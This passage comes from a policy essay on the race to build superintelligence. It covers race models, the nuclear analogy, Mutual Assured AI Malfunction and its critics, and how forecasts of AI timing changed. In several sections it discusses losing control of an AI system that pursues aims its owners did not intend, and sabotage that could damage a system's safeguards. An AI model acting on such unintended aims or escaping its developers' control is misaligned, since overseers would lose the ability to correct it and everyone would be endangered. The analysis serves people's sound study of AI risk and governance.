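Gan found that each competitor races harder when there are more of them, as in the 2016 model. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for everyone, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan also found that if all companies published their discoveries immediately, they would slow to the pace they would keep if they coordinated, since none could get ahead. Gan admits that real companies publish late and keep some research private. Tomasik had raised a related objection to Bostrom's worry that rival teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik argued that the teams would also withhold what they learned about making AI more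 capable, which might slow them all down.

Experiments with people are rarer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more at once, but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that players would behave more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

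Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice when their opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this was weaker and depended on how the researchers analysed the data. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so both should be tested in another experiment. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe from superintelligence would hurt everyone. The experiment is modest evidence that people in a race copy each other's recklessness, but we can learn little from it about how governments would weigh the risk of extinction.

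### Managing the race or banning the weapons

*It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* (Geist, 2016), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the military race had already begun. The article said AI research had always been tied to defence, so nobody could now stop AI from becoming a field of military competition. Geist wanted researchers to manage the race by developing a security culture, meaning a habit of thinking about how armed forces might use their work. Geist also wanted them to monitor new AI weapons and take part in "Track II" diplomacy, informal talks in which private experts from rival countries explore ideas their governments are not ready to negotiate. This would prepare for later arms control.

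Toby Walsh, who led the 2015 open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, told Conn that the race was "happening amongst militaries around the world already", so he agreed with Geist that it had started. Walsh worried about "stupid AI" that could not tell soldiers from civilians, a problem that a ban would directly address.

Geist mainly objected that the proposed ban was too narrow, because some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not select or attack targets. For example, a program that warns a general of an enemy attack might start a war without controlling any weapons. The computer scientist Dan Weld told Conn that a race takes two sides, and each could blame the other while describing its own improvements as harmless. A treaty with precise limits would address this problem, unlike a general promise to avoid a race.

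Ten years after Geist's article, still no treaty banned autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute reported in September 2026 that ministers and UN officials were calling on states to begin negotiating one. The campaign for a ban may still have been worthwhile, since Geist also ultimately wanted arms control, and a treaty on one kind of weapon could give governments practice at it. The race he described also didn't have to be a race to superintelligence. In 2016 the Pentagon was spending heavily on military AI, while its own advisers recommended only modest research on AGI.

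Later events have supported his case for informal diplomacy. American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024 and made little progress. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Private experts might have discovered beforehand that the two sides expected different conversations, but they could not have resolved the disagreement over export controls.

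By 2026 some people wanted much more than management. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July report by Daniel Kokotajlo and others that called for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. Under the proposal, outsiders could see almost everything about a company's work except the trained model itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of openness makes restraint easier. In October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Donald Trump had turned down calls for cooperation, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

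### Would governments take over the research?

The nature of a race between states depends on whether they own the leading AI projects, and Tomasik expected that they eventually would. He argued that because advanced AI threatens national security, the armed forces of powerful countries would not leave it in private hands indefinitely unless they were very naive. He expected the American military to confiscate the work from Google or Facebook at some point, if it was not already secretly ahead of them. He cited the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as evidence that the government could succeed when it tried. He also quoted Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, who thought governments would probably outspend any private company once they took superhuman AI seriously.

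Tomasik allowed for three exceptions. An intelligence explosion might happen before anyone noticed, the developers might work in secret, or they might move to a country that would protect them. None of these had happened by late 2026, yet private companies still led the field, as Sullivan had predicted. They worked openly in the United States and told investors about the dangers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its draft prospectus for selling shares to the public, which also set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. Altman's expectation about money had also been wrong so far, because private investors were willing to invest enormous sums.

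Washington mostly asked the companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". They agreed to outside evaluation and oversight by independent boards. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Even if these checks make each system safer, a company still gains as much as before by going faster.

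*MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in June that Trump was open to partial public ownership. A month later, Altman was suggesting that leading companies give American sovereign funds 5 per cent of their shares, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). A stake of that size would bring in money but not control. No takeover had happened by the end of October, when the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for one in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Tomasik had also said that governments might "at least partner closely" with a company such as Google, and this weaker prediction fits the evidence better. He set no date for a takeover, so it could still happen.

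He thought a race between governments might be preferable to one among a dozen private developers, who would find it harder to coordinate. The 2016 model supports his preference for fewer competitors, and Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge. But governments may mind losing to each other more than companies do. In the model, with a maximum capability of 2 and public information, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 45 per cent chance of disaster on average. If two governments replaced them and enmity rose to 1, the chance would be 42 per cent, so the extra hostility would cancel nearly all the benefit of having fewer competitors.

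## How far does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold?

The nuclear arms race is an obvious precedent for two hostile governments racing to build something that might destroy them both. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to apply that precedent to AI. It proposes that great powers deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy charity. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI companies, at the time. Whether their proposal could work depends partly on how closely superintelligence resembles nuclear weapons.

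### Lessons of the atomic age

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. People who want their own country to reach superintelligence first are hoping for a more lasting version of that monopoly, but the atomic monopoly gave the United States little power over the Soviet Union. It didn't stop Stalin from tightening his hold on eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948. The Americans had only about ten bombs in 1946, few aircraft that could carry them and little wish for another war. A lead in superintelligence would be worth more if it quickly led to large numbers of finished weapons, but those weapons would still have to be manufactured.

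Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The American government tried negotiation instead. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented its plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onward, and would inspect the rest. No country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for cheating. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

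The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the opposite order, with a ban on the weapons first and controls afterwards. His government was secretly building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors or a weaker veto. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, because a system of control would have been pointless without the Soviet Union.

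Bill Joy drew a lesson about speed from the failure, but the failure also shows a disagreement over the order of steps that would come up again with AI. The country in front wants inspections before it gives up its lead, while the country behind wants the lead gone before it lets inspectors in. The diplomats of 1946 had the great advantage of negotiating after everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima. Diplomats negotiating over superintelligence would have to agree on controls before anyone had seen the danger, since afterwards might be too late.

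Deterrence is the most famous lesson. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the military had existed to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". By the 1960s each superpower could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the other, which strategists called mutual assured destruction (MAD). This suggests that two governments can avoid catastrophe without trusting each other. However, forty years without nuclear war does not show that the arrangement was safe, because even with a 1 per cent chance of war each year, the world would have had about a two-in-three chance of avoiding one for that long.

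Arms control came later, mostly after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1963 they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and in 1972 they agreed to limit some of their missiles. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. John F. Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but in 2026 only nine did. This is the most encouraging precedent for limiting AI, although the treaty came 23 years after the first bomb.

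### Comparing the two technologies

These lessons carry over only if the features that made them possible carry over too.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | A test leaves radioactive traces | Large data centres are visible, but their systems' abilities are not | Partly |
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips | Mostly, for now |
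| Ownership | States | Mostly private companies | No |
| Civilian value | Large, but in separate products | Very large, often in the same product | Weakly |
| Copying | A thief gets a design | A thief gets a nearly finished product | No |
| Verification | Inspectors can count and weigh things | Inspectors can count chips but not abilities | Partly |
| Control | A bomb has no aims | A system may act on aims its owner did not intend | No |

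Preparations for a nuclear weapon can also be hard to see. Before the first Soviet test, the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Spies and analysts had misjudged the preparations badly, and only the explosion settled the question. Even after weather aircraft with special paper filters collected radioactive samples, some senior American officials refused to believe that their monopoly was over, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point. AI has no equivalent of an explosion. The Modern War Institute expects recognition of superintelligence to be slow and disputed, so even the developers might not know at first that they had built it.

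Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree mainly about this uncertainty in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Kreps argues that the dangerous time is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because it leads companies to cut corners on safety. In Kreps's argument, stability comes mostly from openness, but governments in a race have strong reasons to keep secrets.

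The comparison works best for scarce inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium. One company in Taiwan makes most of the best chips, using machines that only one Dutch company sells, so the bottleneck is at least as narrow as the nuclear one. But physics keeps the minimum amount of fissile material a bomb needs roughly constant, whereas better methods keep reducing the computing power that a given level of AI requires. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released a model that had cost far less than its American competitors. Senior officials in Washington admitted they were surprised. A limit on chips would therefore have to become stricter over time to keep preventing the same level of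 AI.

Governments owned nuclear weapons from the start. Private firms ran many of the factories, but they worked in secret under government contracts. AI companies sell their systems to the public, and some publish the trained models for anyone to download. A president could decide to stop making plutonium, but stopping AI research would require regulating or taking over companies with millions of customers.

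A trained AI model is easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the American bomb, but Soviet engineers still needed reactors and factories to make the nuclear material. A spy who steals a trained model's file has most of what the developer spent billions on, and needs only enough chips to run it. Theft could also shorten a monopoly. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China might stay competitive by stealing American models even if its own industry fell behind.

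In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain how a technology's civilian uses affect how easily limits on it can be verified. An inspector can tell a warship from a ferry without learning how either is built, so limits on warships are fairly easy to check. Nuclear technology has civilian uses, but it occupies a small part of the economy and needs distinctive buildings. They place AI in an arms-control "dead zone", where military and civilian versions look the same and are widespread. To check that a rival is keeping its promises, inspectors would have to examine so much that they would learn its military and commercial secrets.

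Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, for example by requiring separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts. The cartel might help with weapons, but it would do little about loss of control, which could begin with a civilian system that complied with every labelling rule.

The most important difference is that a country might not be able to control a superintelligence it owned. Wildeford and Delaney note that nuclear weapons are inert and very difficult to set off without a human decision. An accidental nuclear war would have involved people misreading a radar screen or ignoring an order, and governments could reduce that danger with locks, procedures and telephone lines. The builders of a superintelligence would also have to worry about what the system was trying to do. During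 the Cold War, countries saw possessing nuclear weapons as the source of their security, but a country would be less safe if it possessed a superintelligence it couldn't control.

### Aircraft, computers and germs

In July 2017 Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan compared AI with earlier aerospace, cyber and biological technologies as well as nuclear technology. They wrote their study, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, at Harvard's Belfer Center for the director of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. They drew three policy goals from the four cases: preserving America's technological lead, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and reducing catastrophic risk.

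Allen and Chan's study went further than JASON, which had dismissed such fears six months earlier. The Washington Times (2017) quotes the study as saying that superintelligent systems posed "a potentially existential threat to humanity", based on hypotheses that Allen and Chan called "speculative but plausible". They did not say the threat was likely, but an intelligence agency had now received a study that listed it among the things policy should address.

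Allen and Chan also thought that the effect of technologies such as autonomous robots on war could rival that of nuclear weapons, according to Simonite (2017) in *Wired*. This comparison was about military importance and did not imply that the same methods of control would work. Allen preferred a comparison with aircraft. In 1899 the leading powers agreed at The Hague to a five-year ban on dropping weapons from the air. The ban lapsed, and aircraft were soon killing people in the First World War. He took this as a sign that some technologies are too useful for armed forces to resist.

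The other cases resemble AI in ways that the bomb does not. Computer viruses are easy to copy, and private companies own most of the networks they attack. In biology, a laboratory accident can release something that spreads by itself and that nobody can call back, which is closer to loss of control than anything in the nuclear case. Biologists set an example when they paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and agreed on safety rules the following year. However, they were a small community without much money at stake, while AI companies in 2026 were large and rich.

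Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, argued in *Survival* in 2018 that AI, as a technology for making decisions, could change strategy more deeply than nuclear weapons did, even though no single AI system has a bomb's destructive power. Nuclear weapons changed what leaders had to fear, but leaders still made the decisions. If Payne was right, theories of deterrence built on human fear and caution would be least reliable where machines had the most influence.

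### Would superintelligence cancel the bomb?

The case for deterring a rival's AI project depends on the belief that superintelligence could bring world domination. Nuclear-armed states would be hard to dominate because they could destroy an attacker's cities. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that superintelligence probably would not change this.

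To attack safely, a country would have to destroy or disable nearly all of its opponent's nuclear weapons at once. As a simplified example, suppose the opponent has 200 warheads in separate places, and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The attacker would destroy all 200 only about 13 per cent of the time. Even at 99.9 per cent for each warhead, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives. The attacker also could not rehearse under real conditions, so it would have to rely on an untested plan.

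The chances might not be independent, because a superintelligence that took control of the opponent's command system could disable every weapon at once. Fearon answers that governments can disconnect such systems from outside networks, choose among plans at random and find ways to deliver weapons without missiles. It is possible to imagine a machine that could defeat all these measures, perhaps by manipulating a country's leaders. But Fearon thinks that if people may assume any ability that physics allows, the only policy that makes sense is to destroy all AI research immediately.

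The Modern War Institute reaches a similar conclusion about submarines and mobile missiles, which are hard to attack because they are hard to find. AI might find submarines by detecting tiny changes in water temperature, but it could also run decoy submarines and insert false images into satellite pictures. The Institute expects the old contest between hiding and finding to speed up, with temporary advantages that neither side can measure well. Geist, who wrote in 2016 that it was too late to stop the AI arms race, went further in a 2023 book on AI and nuclear war, arguing that no computer can solve some of the problems involved in finding every weapon.

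Given these arguments, sudden domination seems less likely, but Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. An exaggerated fear of superintelligence could also lead a government to weaken human control over its nuclear weapons. North Korea announced in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately". The Modern War Institute suggests that other countries might automate more of their retaliation if they worried it might fail.

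### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues divide their strategy into three parts. The first is deterrence between great powers. The second is non-proliferation, which means keeping AI that could help make weapons away from terrorists and other rogue actors. This would be done mainly by tracking chips, guarding trained models against theft and building safeguards into the models. The third is competitiveness, which includes making more chips at home and using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces. A government could adopt most of the second and third parts even if it thought deterrence would fail.

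The deterrence part is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the position of the AI superpowers, since each could probably damage the other's projects by means ranging from covert cyberattack to, in the extreme, a military strike on data centres. They want governments to turn an unspoken danger into a stable and predictable arrangement. It would need four conditions:

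1. Rivals can see a bid for dominance while there is still time to act.
2. They are able to disrupt it.
3. The state making the bid believes that they would.
4. The disruption doesn't grow into a general war.

Under the proposed supporting measures, governments would tell each other which projects they could not accept, agree on an escalation ladder so that small responses come before large ones, build data centres away from cities, and gradually supplement espionage with inspections. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival lost hope of stopping them and went to war instead.

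That last measure is hard to reconcile with non-proliferation. A laboratory would have to be secure enough to keep out a terrorist group, but open enough for a rival superpower to watch it and, if necessary, disrupt it. Meeting both conditions would be difficult, and a company worried about theft would have no reason to try.

The comparison with MAD that MAIM's name invites is misleading. Under MAD, a country that can retaliate after any attack can wait to see whether an alarm is false. MAIM gives a worried country a reason to act early, because the danger is that its rival will finish building superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, accepts that MAIM rests on preemption and not retaliation, and compares it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United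 States and China could each destroy a country that attacked its project.

### Critics and replies

The most basic criticism is that rivals may misjudge each other's progress. Arnold argues that counting chips and data centres can lead to errors in both directions. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and order needless sabotage, or they might miss a better algorithm that needed few chips. If each side also knows that the other may strike on thin evidence, each has a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM, and that MAIM at least gives governments a reason to talk and accept inspections. That reply has some merit, but a doctrine that makes sabotage respectable could also make it more common, so MAIM has to be compared with other ways of managing the race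 as well as with having no plan.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs those inspections to detect. It would first have to threaten something else that the rival values, which looks more like blackmail than deterrence.

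Critics also say that nobody knows what level of AI progress would trigger a response from rivals. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without people. They expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to respond. They add that deterrence often works without exact lines. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on essential services could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be.

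The example is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a national blackout on the day it happened, whereas AI's share of research work was rising gradually. A rival in late 2026 would have found it hard to say which further increase turned ordinary progress into a bid for dominance. Abecassis adds that a line at automated research is about as late as one could be drawn, and leaves little room for mistakes. He would draw it much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in huge data centres. Governments could watch those activities more easily, but they would have to give up many of AI's benefits to respect the line.

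Sabotage might also fail to stop a determined country. Developers can restore earlier versions of a damaged system and replace broken machines. Abecassis reports that in the tabletop exercises he knew of, in which players act as governments in an imagined crisis, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects. Both projects slowed but continued. He admits that the sample is small, and players in a game risk nothing, but the exercises are some evidence that sabotage would not end the race.

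In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a country loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or is successfully sabotaged. The threat of sabotage therefore adds little reason to stop.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose that winning the race is worth *V* to a country, that rivals have a chance *p* of stopping it, and that sabotage costs it *C* on top of what it would have lost by stopping voluntarily. On average it gains nothing by racing if:

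*p* × *C* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *V*, which simplifies to *p* ≥ *V* ÷ (*V* + *C*)

If the extra loss, *C*, is a quarter of the value of winning, sabotage must have at least an 80 per cent chance of success to deter the country. If there is no extra loss, sabotage must be certain to succeed. Rivals can raise *C* by threatening factories, banks or cities as well as AI projects, but then they are threatening the wider war that the escalation ladder was meant to avoid.

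Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a country keeps racing. The country would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of improving it, and might choose less alarming methods to avoid provoking anyone. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would learn how hostile it was. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would continue whatever the consequences. These are good reasons to expect some delay, which could be valuable, but they fall short of the original promise that rivals would prevent a bid for dominance.

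Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat would be believable. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China would have to risk nuclear war to stop an American project, and its leaders might prefer to risk American domination. Most governments also regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But nuclear norms changed after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and nothing comparable had happened with AI.

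Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) draws a different lesson from the Cold War. Nuclear forces became more stabilising once they could survive an attack, so the paper proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little. This is almost the reverse of MAIM, which needs AI projects to stay vulnerable. Resilience reduces the incentive to go to war over AI, but it also makes a reckless project harder for outsiders to stop.

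*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) treats MAIM as an example of hype about military AI's effect on deterrence. But the idea has reached people who once negotiated over nuclear warheads. Christopher Ford, who was responsible for non-proliferation at the State Department in Trump's first term, co-wrote a 2025 article with Craig Wiener on strategy in a superintelligence arms race for a defence studies journal.

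### Can deterrence prevent loss of control?

Threats are useless once a laboratory has lost control, so deterrence has to influence the decision to start a dangerous project. MAIM helps with this. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a rival has a reason to stop a reckless attempt at superintelligence in either case, because it might be dominated if the developers kept control and destroyed if they lost it. Officials in Beijing or Washington therefore would not have to settle whether superintelligence can be controlled before deciding that they did not want the other side to build it.

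MAIM addresses only some of the ways that control could be lost. Governments using it would watch for a bid for dominance, but a company could lose control of a system it had built to sell and that no foreign government had seen as a threat. Two countries at about the same level might also tolerate each other's projects because neither was getting ahead. Both could then keep taking the same risk, and the balance of power would be stable until one of them had an accident.

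Sabotage could even cause the accident. The Modern War Institute warns that feeding false data to a superintelligent system might damage the safeguards that keep its behaviour acceptable. It suggests that nuclear powers might therefore agree one day not to interfere with certain systems. A country that expects sabotage is also likely to work more secretly, so fewer outsiders can notice its mistakes.

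Seventy years of theory about nuclear weapons has given experts on nuclear strategy little to say about artificial entities that threaten security through their own agency. Fearon lists this among five security problems that RAND researchers had identified with AGI. He gives an opinion on the other four but acknowledges that he has no considered view on this one.

A less famous part of the Cold War may be a more useful comparison. In the 1960s the United States fitted electronic locks to some of its nuclear weapons so that nobody could use them without a code. American officials described the idea in public, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would copy it, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rival AI powers have the same reason to share methods of keeping systems under control. Sharing them would be harder, because a method that makes an AI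 system more obedient may also make it a better weapon, whereas the locks did not make bombs more powerful.

Brundage's proposal in the collection by Kreps and colleagues fits the problem better than MAIM does. He wants countries to agree on basic safety and security standards, check that laboratories meet them, and reward those that comply. Those that break the standards would face sanctions and, in extreme cases, threats of force. A laboratory would therefore get into trouble for being careless, not simply for being ahead. But the standards would be hard to write. Inspectors could confirm that a laboratory had followed them, but nobody in 2026 knew which rules would be enough to keep a superintelligence under control.

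## Was it too far off to matter?

Most official advisers in 2016 saw no urgency about controlling a superintelligence because they thought even AGI was decades away. This was the most common objection to treating the risk as a serious policy matter. Someone can accept the forecast and still reject the conclusion that governments could wait.

### What the forecasters of 2016 said

John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer, made the boldest official forecast in the letter that opens the White House report. They thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years, or before October 2036. In the body of the report, the National Science and Technology Council said only that this was "at least decades" away. In a submission to the White House that MIRI reprinted, Sven Koenig wrote on behalf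 of a society of AI researchers that superhuman general intelligence was "decades away and might never be realized".

JASON gave no date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its members saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI", and wrote that the techniques behind the AI boom "may impact AGI only modestly". That prediction about where general intelligence would come from turned out to matter more than their description of the evidence in 2016.

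For support, JASON quoted the first panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which plans to review the field every few years. The panel found no imminent threat and noted that nobody had built a machine with self-sustaining long-term goals or was likely to in the near future. But it looked only as far as 2030, and a researcher who expected dangerous machines in 2045 could have agreed with its statement. The statement therefore gave little support to JASON's remark that talk of existential threats was uninformed.

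### The surveys behind them

The National Science and Technology Council also cited a survey in which half of the respondents thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. Bostrom himself had run the survey with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013, and they published it as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people they approached, 170 replied, and the median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

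The largest group of respondents had attended AGI conferences, and such people probably expect AGI sooner than their colleagues do. But Müller and Bostrom also wrote to the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and the 29 who replied gave median dates of 2024, 2050 and 2070.

Neither set of answers fits the phrase "very unlikely". If the median respondent's estimate rose evenly from 10 per cent in 2022 to 50 per cent in 2040, it would reach about 41 per cent by 2036. The same calculation gives 28 per cent for the most-cited researchers. The Council was right to call the survey's predictions highly uncertain, but that uncertainty was a poor reason to make a more confident forecast than the experts had given.

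Katja Grace and several colleagues ran a larger survey in 2016 and released the results the following year in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted 1,634 researchers who had presented work at one of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2025, and an even chance by 2061, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When Grace's team asked about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the date for even odds moved to about 2138. The 77-year gap suggests that most respondents had no settled view.

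### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat to humanity. He distrusted Müller and Bostrom's survey because of the groups they had approached, so he polled the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whom the association elects for distinguished work in the field. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked only when they thought we would achieve it. Of the 193 fellows, 80 replied.

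None of them chose the next 10 years, six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported that 92.5 per cent thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November. Russell, who had answered the poll, complained that Etzioni had misconstrued his response. He and Dafoe pointed out that the poll contained no question about danger. They also quoted Bostrom's statement in *Superintelligence* that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close.

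Dafoe and Russell also showed that the two surveys were consistent. Müller and Bostrom's respondents typically expected human-level AI around 2040, and gave a 75 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within another 30 years. Many people with those views would have chosen "more than 25 years" in 2016, and Etzioni would have counted them as unconcerned even if they thought the eventual danger was serious. The same experts could therefore appear to support both sides, since one side cited their timelines and the other cited their worries about the risk.

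Evidence about researchers' fears was limited. Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the most-cited researchers who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. That could be as few as 15 people, and "bad" includes outcomes much milder than extinction.

Dafoe and Russell were right that a distant threat can still be dangerous. An asteroid due to hit the Earth in 50 years is as deadly as one due next month. But the timing affects when people need to act, so Etzioni's poll was relevant. A government could wait decades to start on a deflector that takes five years to build, but it would already be late if the work takes 60. Neither side estimated how long it would take to prepare for superintelligence, so the exchange could not settle whether governments should start.

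### Ten years on

Ajeya Cotra is a researcher at METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems and rates software tasks by how long a human expert would need for them. In January 2026, the best model METR had measured succeeded half the time on tasks of about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. A model released weeks later scored about 12 hours, so in March she already thought her forecast much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR had few tasks that long and the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, METR's own staff had described a similar difficulty with tests of AI research ability in the title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and getting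 harder to measure*.

AI was also doing much of the work of building AI. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's leaders estimated that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code, including scripts and experiments. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's developers were producing eight times as much code as before they had such tools. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, since more code is not the same as more progress. In a survey of 130 employees that March, the median estimate was that one new model had quadrupled their output, and the company thought even this estimate was a little high.

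An outside team from METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed internal test results and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

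This is the best evidence so far that the feedback Good described in 1965 has begun, but the estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

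AI models performed less impressively in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google used AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecasts implied that models could complete tasks 33 times longer than OpenAI's data showed and 41 times longer than Google's. Test tasks usually have clear instructions and a checkable answer, which research often lacks. Naam's comparison is evidence against the fastest forecasts, but models could still be far better than anyone expected in 2016, even if they are far worse than their test scores suggest.

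The researchers Grace surveyed got the order of events badly wrong. They expected a robot to fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but did not expect machines to do publishable research in mathematics until about 2060. By late 2026, AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while the researcher Ege Erdil was still predicting that robots would fold laundry at human speed the following year.

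### The forecasts of late 2026

By 19 November the defence press had covered the prospect. Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026), in Defense One, reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

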